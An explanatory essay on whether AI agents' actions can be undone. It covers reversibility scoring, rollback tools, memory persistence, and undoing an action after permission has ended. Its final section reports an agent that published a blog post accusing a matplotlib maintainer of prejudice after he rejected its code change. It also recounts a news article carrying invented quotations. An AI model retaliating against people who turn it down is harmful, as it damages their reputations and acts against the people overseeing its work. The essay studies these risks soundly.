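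*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the reversibility of actions from 0 to 1 and blocks any plan that scores below 0.8. A plan gets the score of its least reversible step. If two steps score 1 and the third is a booking that can be cancelled at a loss rated 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and the system blocks the plan. In simulated airline customer service, this improved the results of four of six models but made the two strongest worse. Across three types of service, it helped in only 8 of 18 cases. Customers often want something that is hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order, so blocking such actions can mean failing to help them.

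One proposed category covers actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. It is especially useful when other people are involved. An agent can undo creating a shared folder by deleting it, but only until a colleague puts a file in it. The action's label then has to change, even though the agent has done nothing more.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that shows these labels to the user. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists what it can restore and marks what it can't. If a colleague has changed the same document, it asks the user to resolve the conflict instead of overwriting the colleague's work. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two agents without a restore command never did.

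Thirty-seven people also compared TaskVM with a chat interface. Both displayed recordings with the same outcomes, but participants trusted TaskVM more and felt more able to recover from mistakes. The extra trust is justified only if the labels are right.

### Can an agent always forget?

Zhai and colleagues study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. Their method goes back to just before the first costly action that conflicts with the new request, reverses or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as those from starting again and wasted less than a tenth as many steps.

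They divide the agent's state into the outside world and the agent's own *context*, the text the model is working from. They say the context can always be rolled back by deleting the later part. This is right in a narrow sense, because if nothing else about the model has changed, it will respond just as it would have if it had never read the deleted text.

But many agents also store information outside their context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that save notes, summaries and learned skills between sessions, and some that change the model's weights. If an agent reads a wrong price and saves it in a summary, cutting the context leaves the summary in place, and the agent may read the wrong price again the next day.

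Forgetting can also cause mistakes. Suppose an agent emails a client the wrong date and then sends a correction. If its context is rolled back to before the first email, it no longer remembers either message, though the client does. Zhai and colleagues' method gives the agent the current state of the world when it resumes, which is easy with simulated tools. A real agent would need to check its sent mail. Ding and colleagues describe a more expensive version of this problem. After returning to a saved state, an agent may repeat a payment request in slightly different words, so the bank treats it as new and pays twice. To prevent this, the system must keep a record of the payment that survives the rollback.

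Nobody can remove the email from the client's memory. If the same company runs another agent that read the email, it could cut that agent's context back to before the email too, but the agent would lose whatever it had done since. CoAgent instead adds a notice to the other agent's context and leaves the outdated information in place. The company can't change the context of an agent that belongs to another company.

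In Zhai and colleagues' account, how hard an action is to undo depends on the available actions, not on the agent's method. But as with the cancelled holiday, it also depends on what other people have done since.

### Rollback after permission has ended

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Those 27 include works that restore an agent's stored facts or compensate for a half-finished task, and the reviewers think very few undo a completed outside effect such as a payment. The review covers only part of the field, but extra searches aimed at rollback and related topics didn't remove the imbalance.

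An agent may also have lost the right to undo what it did. Suppose a contractor's agent gives Ben access to a folder on Monday, and the contractor's permission ends on Friday. The next week, someone notices that Ben shouldn't have access. If the agent removes him, it acts without permission. If an administrator restores the whole system to its state before Monday, Ben loses access but the contractor's permission is restored too.

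Ding and colleagues argue that a rollback needs current permission, like any other action, and must not restore permission that has ended. They found no benchmark that tests whether an agent can undo an action after its permission has lapsed. In Ben's case, the folder's present owner can remove him if there is a record of which action let him in, but he will keep any files he has copied.

Shared memory makes rollback harder because other agents may have already used what is stored there. If one agent stores a false fact, others may copy it into their summaries and plans, and deleting the original doesn't correct the copies. Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and restores only what passes a check. Like causal-consistent undo, the method follows the chain of dependence, so it needs a record of what each item was derived from. Agents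 often lose that record when they summarize. Ding and colleagues found almost no work on rollback across several agents.

### A blog post about a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion of the code change. It later published an apology (Willison, 2026).

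It's unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator called the project a social experiment and denied requesting the post or reading it beforehand, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. Activity records show that the agent published the post 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous work. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but the records don't show what instructions it had.

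By the usual measures of side effects, the agent did no damage to the library, because its code was never added. The blog post might also count as reversible, since publishing a page means creating a file, which Zhai and colleagues list as reversible. Kang and colleagues give a score of 0 to effects on the outside world, and that category fits what happened better.

| What happened | What later put it right | What remained |
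|---|---|---|
| The agent offered a code change | Shambaugh rejected it, so the library stayed the same | The time that volunteers spent on it |
| The agent published its accusations | The agent and its operator apologized | Readers who believed the accusations |
| The news site Ars Technica published invented quotations from Shambaugh | The site withdrew the article and admitted the error | An archived copy, and readers who misunderstood the withdrawal |
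| The agent went on working | The operator shut it down | Six more days of activity after the post |

The apology didn't replace the accusations, and Shambaugh was still linking to the original post after the operator came forward. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. He can't know how many of those commenters later read the apology or changed their minds.

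The first mistake led to a separate one in an Ars Technica article. A reporter had used AI while writing about the incident, and the article attributed statements to Shambaugh that he had never made. The site took the article down and explained briefly that it hadn't met the site's standards. The withdrawal corrected the belief that Shambaugh had made those statements, but it led some readers to conclude, wrongly, that the whole story about the agent was false.

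The agent's profile eventually carried a notice that the agent would stop all activity, and its operator was deleting the machine it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Deleting the machine prevents further posts from it, but also destroys any records there that the operator hadn't shared. Shambaugh had wanted the agent shut down, but he asked the code-hosting site GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record, and asked Ars Technica to restore its article with an explanation of what was wrong with it.
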